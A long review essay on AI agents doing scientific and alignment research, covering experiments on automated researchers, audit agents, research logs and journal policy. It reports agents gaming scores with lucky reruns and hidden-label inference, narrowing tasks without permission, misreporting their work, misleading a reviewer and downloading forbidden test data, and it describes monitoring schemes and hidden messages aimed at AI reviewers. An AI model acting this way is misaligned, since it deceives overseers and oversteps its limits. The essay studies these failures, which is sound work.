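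A rule on method did little to prevent this. In pilot runs the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the team barred them from writing for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course, although it had 110 hours left. Software can make an agent wait, but waiting doesn't improve its judgment about which ideas deserve a better test. Criticism didn't help much either, because the agents responded mostly by adding caveats, even though AI reviewers identified many of the weaknesses that the human authors later raised.

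Africa also thought the results looked like they came from choices made after the fact. The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. People can therefore also use a full record to clear an agent of the worst suspicions raised by a bad paper.

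Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more agents on more problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy. In 90, the paper did not match its code, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done.

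The agents also made their tasks smaller. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs and found that in 21 the agent had cut experiments, chosen an easier comparison or narrowed the goal without permission. In 58 runs, it had checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether the work was complete against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs finished, though four planned experiments had never started.

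A submission failed if it missed a single item. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra satisfied 98% of the items on honesty and accuracy, and 11 of its 15 submissions passed that check completely. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which may have helped it. Six of the nine agents had no passing submission even when Lee and colleagues allowed a tenth of the honesty and accuracy items to fail.

The task instructions had stated all these requirements in advance, including that each agent submit records such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a log of each training run. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. A journal that asked agents to document their own work would probably get similar gaps, which is another reason to have the scaffold write the log.

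### What journals require and scientists want

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) report in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that most publishers and journals now forbid listing an AI system as a co-author. They also see growing agreement that authors should disclose their use of AI, but no agreement on which uses to disclose, how much detail to give or where in the paper to put the disclosure. Such a disclosure names the tool, but it would not have revealed the overlapping data in the workshop paper or the invented datasets in Luo's tests.

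Resnik and colleagues argue that a scientist who uses an agent must oversee it, disclose precisely what it did, and answer for the work after publication. They suggest supervising an agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. If the agent fabricates data, they would hold the scientist morally responsible, because otherwise nobody would be. They consider it reckless to publish an agent's output without reviewing it, and under US federal rules recklessness can be enough for a finding of misconduct.

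This gives scientists a strong reason to check, but not the means to do so. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* points out that an agent may run for days or weeks, which can be too long for a scientist to review. A scientist who must answer for such a run needs a record they can search afterwards, so the duty to oversee agents strengthens the case for full logs.

Mohammad Hosseini, one of the paper's authors, goes further in a newspaper article, *Does science need autonomous AI?* (Hosseini, 2026), concluding that science does not need autonomous research tools. He argues that their promised savings leave out the work of supervising the tools, checking their results and redoing what they get wrong. He would prefer people to do the research and AI to check it.

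The argument about cost is weaker where a check is quick and reliable, and Hosseini does not treat such cases separately. His alternative also depends on AI being good at checking. Luo's auditor made the wrong judgment about a quarter of the time even with the full record, and human scientists rarely keep records that complete.

Working scientists seem more willing to use agents if they can see what the agents did. The American research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Many wanted agents to take over time-consuming work such as coding and processing large datasets. Their concerns about trust covered validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Ai2 concludes that even a correct result may be unusable if researchers cannot inspect how the agent produced it, or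 if the agent opened files it had no permission to read.

Checking only the agent's results would not satisfy these scientists, because they also want to know how it behaved. But the 17 people came from a network that Ai2 had already built, so they cannot represent scientists in general. People also tend to ask for more transparency in an interview than they have time to use.

### Burden, confidentiality and gaming

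Oversight may take so much time that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Resnik and colleagues reply that researchers should not give up rigour and accountability for efficiency, and that close supervision is justified while the tools are new. They accept that routine work such as molecular screening might become highly automated later. Their reply is less convincing for exploratory results that nobody will act on until someone has repeated them.

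Keeping full logs is less of a burden than supervision because it takes almost no human time, but reading them can take a lot. In Lee's study, one model's typical run had more than 4,400 recorded steps. A journal could require authors to deposit their full logs, then read the logs for a random sample of papers and for any paper that someone challenges. AI auditors could help, though they miss things too. In one example from *DiscoveryAgent*, all three failed to notice that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

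Full logs can also expose things that researchers have to keep private. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs of one project because the original paper was still unpublished. In one of their runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. Publishing those files without checking them would have exposed the token. If an agent works with medical records, its log might contain details about patients.

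Authors could remove the sensitive parts, but then they could remove embarrassing ones too. Depositing the complete record with the journal or another trusted body would be safer, and that body could let auditors inspect it under a duty of confidentiality. Readers could not check the record themselves, but they would at least know that auditors could.

Once people know that auditors read the logs, some will try to make them look good. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss deliberate misconduct or anything that isn't logged. They also cite reports of researchers hiding messages in papers to win favourable reviews from AI systems, and the same trick might work on an AI that reads logs. *The Age of AI Agents* adds that an agent's answers about its work may not reflect how it reasoned. Auditors should therefore rely on the code, the data and the outputs that the scaffold recorded,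 and give little weight to the agent's explanations.

As with agents that analyse data, even an honest and complete log covers only one run. A full log of the run behind The AI Scientist's accepted paper would not have included the discarded runs. Yamada and colleagues disclosed those runs, but a requirement to publish the log would not have obliged them to. Ding and colleagues found that developers of research agents seldom report how they choose among runs. Journals could ask authors to state how many ideas and runs they started, and to deposit the logs of the failures too. Companies that sell access to models have usage records that could help confirm the number, but nobody has such records for models that researchers run on their own computers.

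## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents a problem in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agents had to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers tried giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps and giving them none.

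In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the strong one had four billion. Some of the weak model's labels were wrong, and a strong model that simply imitates them learns the mistakes too. A good method teaches the strong model the task without passing on those mistakes.

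The score for a method is its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's performance, C is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's performance after training with only the weak labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap, for a PGR of 0.5.

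Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached 0.23 (64.6% in the example). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 (79.4%) in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which started with the code for the human-tuned methods and had far more working hours. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may come from luck or quirks of the data.

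### Fixed steps and free agents

During development, the team gave some agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, check that it ran, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. Agents without a workflow did better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how the agents handled ideas that rested on an untested assumption. Free agents first tested the assumption in a small experiment, whereas the workflow pushed agents from the plan into full training.

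An idea might assume, for instance, that the strong model gives the same answer when the two replies swap places, which an agent can check in minutes. If full training takes F hours, the check takes t hours and the assumption holds with probability p, then checking first saves time on average when

t < (1 − p)F

Suppose training takes two hours, the check takes ten minutes and one assumption in five holds. An agent that never checks spends 120 minutes on each idea. One that checks first spends, on average, 10 minutes plus a fifth of 120, or 34 minutes. In 20 hours it can get through about 35 ideas instead of ten.

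The comparison of workflows is weak evidence, however. It comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues say that they did not validate it at full scale. They describe a consistent pattern over many runs but give no scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, states less cautiously that too much structure badly hurt the agents' progress. The logs also cover only one workflow. A workflow with a step for testing assumptions on a small scale might have done just as well, so the finding is stronger evidence against rushing into full runs than against procedures in general.

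The team drew a similar lesson from the same logs about choosing what to try next. In evolutionary search, a program keeps and alters ideas according to their scores. If an idea scores badly only because its training became unstable, the program may drop the whole approach. An agent can instead read the training log, correct a setting and run the idea again.

### Vague directions and detailed ideas

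One constraint that did help was giving each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. A comparison team of nine agents with no assigned direction improved more slowly and finished lower, at a little under three times the human score.

The undirected agents soon crowded into a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and measured their spread by Shannon entropy:

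H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If eight of them work in one family and the ninth in another, the entropy is 0.5 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed one.

The agents made much less progress, however, when the team gave them more detailed guidance in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved on to something else.

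A vague direction limits where an agent starts but not what it does when an experiment fails. It also solves a problem that no single agent can detect, because self-training may be a sensible choice for each agent but a poor one if all nine make it. But this evidence comes from one team in each condition, so luck may explain part of the gap.

### Gaming the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a second dataset, which tested whether answers to maths problems were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak labels. On a third, about computer code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents trained from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best, and some inferred hidden labels from changes in the score. The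 researchers disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

Under any practical limit on submissions, the agents budgeted them more carefully and kept using the tricks. The tricks disappeared only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, as it did when The AI Scientist selected experiments by test score. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this inflation only slowly. If each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions will exceed the true score by about 3.2 points on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of ten by 1.5. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the inflation. A limit also doesn't prevent shortcuts like picking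 the most common answer, which work on the first attempt.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Their original test sets already included questions that were harder or came from other sources, but the shortcuts for maths and code worked on those too.

### Transfer to new data and larger models

The team applied two methods from the chat data to maths and code, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied on the strong model's judgments before training, and those were much less accurate for code. So luck alone doesn't explain the high scores on the chat data, but a method that works on one dataset may be harmful on another.

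A trial in Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the helpfulness of chat replies, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that this method had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the one that scored 0.97, although Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective. The researchers suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, by asking it only for a one-letter answer.

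### Ideas that people cannot check

Anthropic also worries about "alien science", its term for discoveries, valid or not, that people can no longer assess. Wen and colleagues already describe some of the agents' ideas as alien. One such idea, which scored 0.75, was to rank training examples partly by whether the weak model's label fits how the strong model internally groups similar examples, then train on the higher-ranked half.

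So far, the researchers can follow the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand. The complexity of the agents' methods rose early in the experiment and then levelled off, which is mildly reassuring.

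The maths shortcut is a good reason to want to understand a method even when it works on new data. It passed a test on harder, unfamiliar problems, yet anyone who read a plain description of it would see that it ignored the weak labels. If the description had been incomprehensible, the researchers might have accepted the shortcut.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader assignment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it.

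Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so that a method could not succeed by improving only one benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 45% but a geometric mean of 26%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

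Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also mostly worked in open-ended audits, in which one AI system invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and then grades the responses.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document), their best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

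The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss fairly large losses. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's research blog, reports that the models became worse at following precise instructions under all ten winning methods. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points, which the check could not distinguish from chance with only 200 test questions.

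These agents had much less freedom in how they worked than the earlier ones. In every round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the best one. The software froze the paper before any results existed, as in a preregistration. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent could train and test a model only after both checks.

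So agents can do well under a fixed sequence of steps. Chen and colleagues did not run a version without the sequence, so nobody knows how much it hindered the agents. It probably hindered them less than in the earlier experiment, because full training took only about half an hour. With the same ten-minute check and one-in-five chance as before, checking an assumption first would save 14 minutes per idea instead of 86.

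The monitoring did not stop agents from trying to cheat. A later review of all 1,601 attempts confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%), though it may have missed some. In 26 of these, the agent retrained an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. None of the 39 became one of the ten reported methods.

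### Human ideas and banned methods

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not test or revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

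Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets performed about equally well. This suggests that one more proposal adds little to what the agents can already find in the literature. It does not show that they could manage without human ideas, because all of them had read a survey of published research.

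The researchers then tested diversity directly on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different idea. The teams with five different ideas started out more diverse (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams sharing one idea). That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up near 0.4 bits. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

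This seems to contradict the earlier benefit from assigning different directions, possibly because the literature already contained good methods for jailbreaks, so agents lost little by converging on one. The known methods for learning from weak labels mostly scored around 0.2, so settling on familiar approaches hurt results more. The guidance also differed, since the later agents received complete proposals and had to implement them faithfully before changing them. The jailbreak result is also statistically stronger, with seven teams per condition instead of one.

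Limiting the training methods themselves hurt results much more. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search under three restrictions. In the table below, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and self-distillation trains it to match the probabilities that a copy of itself assigns to each possible next word.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
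|---|---|
| Any training method, any permitted data | 26.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |

Each row is a single search, and the researchers did not test these winners on unseen benchmarks, but the gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is large. Freedom over the data did not make up for losing the right training method, and someone writing the rule in advance might not have known which method that was.

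For sycophancy and power seeking, the researchers tried approving only methods that an AI judge found surprising enough. This rule pushed the agents away from familiar ideas, and their scores matched or exceeded those of the unrestricted searches. In the open-ended audits, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so a more novel method is not necessarily better.

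Chen and colleagues also revisited the problem of production models by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the result of the trial with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent had optimized for this audit, and alignment training for a released model has to cover far more than ten failures.

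### Runs that people misread

Arcadia Impact, an alignment research organization, found that a steadily rising score can hide problems. It gives a task to teams of four to six Claude agents, which typically work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scores each finding, and a leaderboard ranks them. To see what an agent is doing, the researchers copy its conversation partway through and question the copy. An agent could lie in these interviews, but the interviews revealed problems that the scores had not.

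In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. But the interviews showed that one agent had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor, another was optimizing directly for the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping that one would score well by chance.

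Another team of agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that the behaviour would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless. They invented harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia's researchers consider this their most successful run by far, and a repeat went much the same way. They think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer improve their score. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private shorthand that people struggled to verify it.

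In the most open-ended run, agents collected evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge graded each draft. The agents soon learned that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher one. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to do better research, but the agents went back to maximizing the score, as they had originally been told to do.

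The researcher dismissed a repeat of that run as worthless, although the interviews showed that it included periods of real work. One agent restarted with an empty memory and began gathering data from an online forum, then went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. So people overrated the run on concepts and underrated this one.

### A human invention the agents could not match

Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, set agents a harder target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether the agents could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. That technique, self-distillation policy optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper on it. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up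 with ideas, test them and decide when to stop.

Neither model came close to the gain from the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation, although their own records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both write-ups described supposedly new mechanisms at length without making clear that these had little effect or already existed. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check every result, which removes much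 of the benefit of using an agent.

Coming up with the human technique was only part of the difficulty, since newer models that probably knew the paper from their training still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the technique without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments.

### Why the results differ

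The amount of freedom cannot explain why some of these agents succeeded and others failed. Free agents did very well with weak labels and poorly on Epoch's task, while the agents on the ten alignment failures did well under a fixed procedure. The age of the models doesn't explain it either, because both models that failed to match the human technique are newer than the Claude Opus 4.6 agents that reached 0.97.

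The human competition varied a great deal, as the table shows.

| Task | Human work used for comparison | Agents' result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from weak labels | Four known methods, tuned for a week | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 |
| Reducing alignment failures | Proposals that nobody could revise | Better on all seven failures compared |
| Inventing a training technique | A finished, published technique | 15% of the human gain |

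A published technique has been selected from many attempts, much as the agents' best method was selected from about 150. Epoch's agents might have looked much better if Epoch had compared them with what a few researchers could propose in a day. The headline results therefore exaggerate how much the agents' abilities differ between tasks.

The tasks also differed in how much they rewarded recombining known ideas. Of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% were versions of the same approach, which built on a published one. Building on published work is effective when the literature already contains most of the answer. Epoch asked for something new and judged it against a technique that the agents could not look up.

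Quick, informative feedback probably matters as well. An agent that can test a method in half an hour has time to try many ideas that fail. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished research questions had no score, and they abandoned promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. Arcadia's run on hidden behaviours shows that agents can sometimes make up for a missing score, but those agents could build and run a harder test. Nobody could easily do that for an argument in a blog post.

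Agents in all four projects reran or resubmitted essentially the same work, hoping for a luckier score. This becomes more tempting as real progress slows, because a rerun can still raise the best score when new ideas no longer do. Forcing the agents through a fixed workflow would not remove the temptation. Scoring each method by the average of several runs would reduce it, although an agent could make a trivial change to a method and present it as new. The researchers could prevent this by waiting until the agent had finished, then retraining its chosen method themselves and testing it once on data from a new source.

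## Structured research records and audit agents

The workflow that seemed to hold back Anthropic's agents prescribed each step. Another kind of constraint lets the agent choose its steps but requires it to record each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and its conclusion. People and other AI systems can then search the record for mistakes.

### Evidence that agents ignore

Left to themselves, agents often don't use the evidence they collect. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required investigation, such as identifying the metal ions in a limited sample of a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes.

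The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of traces, marking where the agent formed a hypothesis, tested it, collected evidence or revised its position. People also labelled 25 of the traces, and their labels matched the model's slightly more often than they matched each other's.

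| What happened at least once in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In 71% of traces, the agent never updated a belief. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, then guessed without looking at the list. Another noticed that its proposed molecule did not match a measurement and submitted it anyway.

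These figures sound worse than they are. A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks with a known procedure, where they did best, so many of the ignored results probably didn't matter. An agent also has no reason to change its mind if its first guess is right. All three models are well behind the current ones.

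Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair this reasoning. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But their two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool requests, and neither made the agent respond to evidence. The team also started some agents partway through a successful earlier run. On the detective tasks, this helped only when they started near the end of that run, so good examples were not enough. The team did not test a scaffold that prevents an agent from reaching a verdict without evidence.

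### Beliefs that only evidence can move

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built such a scaffold, which they call the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent chooses its own experiments but has to manage its hypotheses in a register:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis, an observation that would test it, and the probability that it is true.
2. It runs whatever tests it likes.
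3. It attaches each result to a hypothesis and states a new probability. For computations and analyses, the software accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the method was adequate and the result valid.
4. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. If it cannot test a hypothesis any further, it shelves it and gives a reason.

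The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only after attaching evidence to them or reaching a verdict. Every action adds an entry to an append-only log, so nobody can edit or delete earlier entries through the software.

One hypothesis in the paper entered the register with a probability of 0.35. The agent attached a piece of evidence against it and lowered the probability to 0.16. Because this was below 0.2, the software let the agent declare the hypothesis refuted. All these steps stayed in the log.

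A reader can use the two probabilities to work out how strong the agent took the evidence to be. By Bayes' rule,

P₁ / (1 − P₁) = K × P₀ / (1 − P₀)

P₀ and P₁ are the hypothesis's probabilities before and after the evidence, and K is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A drop from 0.35 to 0.16 implies a K of about 0.35, so the agent treated the evidence as nearly three times more likely if the hypothesis was false. An expert could judge from the test whether that was reasonable.

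The agent states the new probability itself, and the software does not calculate it. If the agent had said 0.21 instead of 0.16, the hypothesis would have stayed open. An agent can therefore reach a chosen verdict by stating a number on the right side of the threshold, and it also certifies its own evidence.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with an ordinary planning agent. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools. In three runs each, the agents had to work out which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol followed new evidence with an updated belief 78% of the time.

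This comparison measured the agents' behaviour but not the accuracy of their answers. The difference in behaviour came partly from the setup, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for updating beliefs. The planning agent might have revised its beliefs without stating a probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the agent with the protocol checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but they did not check the planning agent's conclusions in a similar way.

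The register exposed a possible weakness in the agent's testing. Across three research questions, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted or shelved. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so the threshold did little to make the agent test them further. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having an independent agent review the evidence.

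Weaker models struggled to follow the protocol. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any results. Ríos-García and colleagues described the same failure, but a hypothesis with no evidence attached is much easier to spot than an ignored result in thousands of lines of text.

### Free work within a hypothesis

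*DiscoveryAgent* describes a system with more freedom inside each stage of a project and more human control between stages. Each round tests one hypothesis. A "director" agent sends tasks to other agents that write code or search the literature, and decides whether to repeat an analysis, try another or stop. When the round ends, a scientist can accept, edit or replace the hypothesis the system proposes for the next round, or the system can choose by itself.

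The scientist does not have to approve individual steps. The software saves the state of the agents after every task and keeps earlier versions of the code, data and figures, so anyone can go back to the point where a result first appeared. However, the director is not allowed to pursue questions outside the current hypothesis, so an unexpected pattern may have to wait for the next round.

The developers compared a run steered by a scientist with an autonomous one on predicting how mutations change proteins. Across 217 sets of laboratory measurements, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous one. The steered run did better on 134 of the sets. But it used a stronger model to write and run code in most of its rounds, and the two runs had different budgets, so the scientist's steering may explain only part of the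 difference, or none of it.

Keeping such a detailed record does not seem to have hurt performance. An ordinary programming agent that the developers repeatedly told to continue scored 0.530 on the protein task, almost the same as the autonomous run. On a second task, classifying stars that vary in brightness, the autonomous system reached 86.2% balanced accuracy and the programming agent 84.1%. The systems also differed in many other ways, and the developers did not test their system's components separately.

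The record proved most useful when the agent broke a rule. The developers had told it not to obtain the test data for the protein task. An audit agent noticed predictions that the system had stored, traced them to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The developers used saved checkpoints to restore the system to the end of the fifth round, which preserved the work up to that point. Because the instruction had failed, they blocked the relevant web addresses and isolated the files more strictly before resuming from the sixth round. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

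An audit also found a mistake that a human expert's steering had not prevented. In a study of immune cells, the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as related. This undermined the conclusion of that round. A computational biologist had been choosing the hypotheses, which does not require reading the code that tests them.

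### Planted errors

To measure how well audit agents work, the developers took 50 claims from the system's report on the stars and altered 25 of them. They inflated some results, removed warnings from others and described checks that the system had not performed. They repeated this with five different selections of claims and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the altered ones.

The auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full trace and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm would score about 0.965.

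The second number, 0.268, understates how informative the report is. An auditor that called every claim false would score 0.67, but this auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as missing the error. Its low score therefore probably reflects sensible caution as well as ignorance. The auditor still clearly needed the trace, as Luo's auditor did when it looked for faults in The AI Scientist.

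How developers organize the record also affects the audit. The auditor did worse with the records of Kosmos, another AI research system, and of the programming agent than with the tidy record. In one test, the Kosmos report overstated the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The dataset summary lacked the true figure and only pointed to another file that contained it. The gap between the tidy record and the other two grew with smaller auditing models.

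The test measured whether a report matches its trace, not whether the science is right. If an agent runs the wrong analysis and reports it faithfully, an auditor that only compares the report with the trace will miss the error. The mistake with the gene families was of this kind, and someone had to question the method to find it.

The developers then recruited eight people and gave each an hour to review an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper, the code, the trace and an audit agent, and the other four had only the paper and the code. The reviewers with the audit agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. The others reported 21, of which one matched.

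The comparison cannot show how much the trace contributed, because the developers barred the second group from using AI tools. An ordinary AI assistant that could read the code might have found many of the same errors. With four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could also change the result a lot. Even with the audit agent, reviewers found an average of only 3.5 of the 36 planted errors in an hour.

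### A ledger for 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test of shared records so far, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks in 2026. People supplied research topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

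When other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. About a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents also openly corrected an earlier claim before the study came out. The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant result, the agent treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. A ledger cannot prevent that mistake, because the number is correct and can be traced to the right file.

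The experiment also produced a direct comparison of reviewing with and without running code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, whose text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. The referees also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Only running the code showed which criticisms identified real problems. Of those the referees had called major, 77 of 156 overturned the study's main conclusion, compared with 24 of 120 minor ones.

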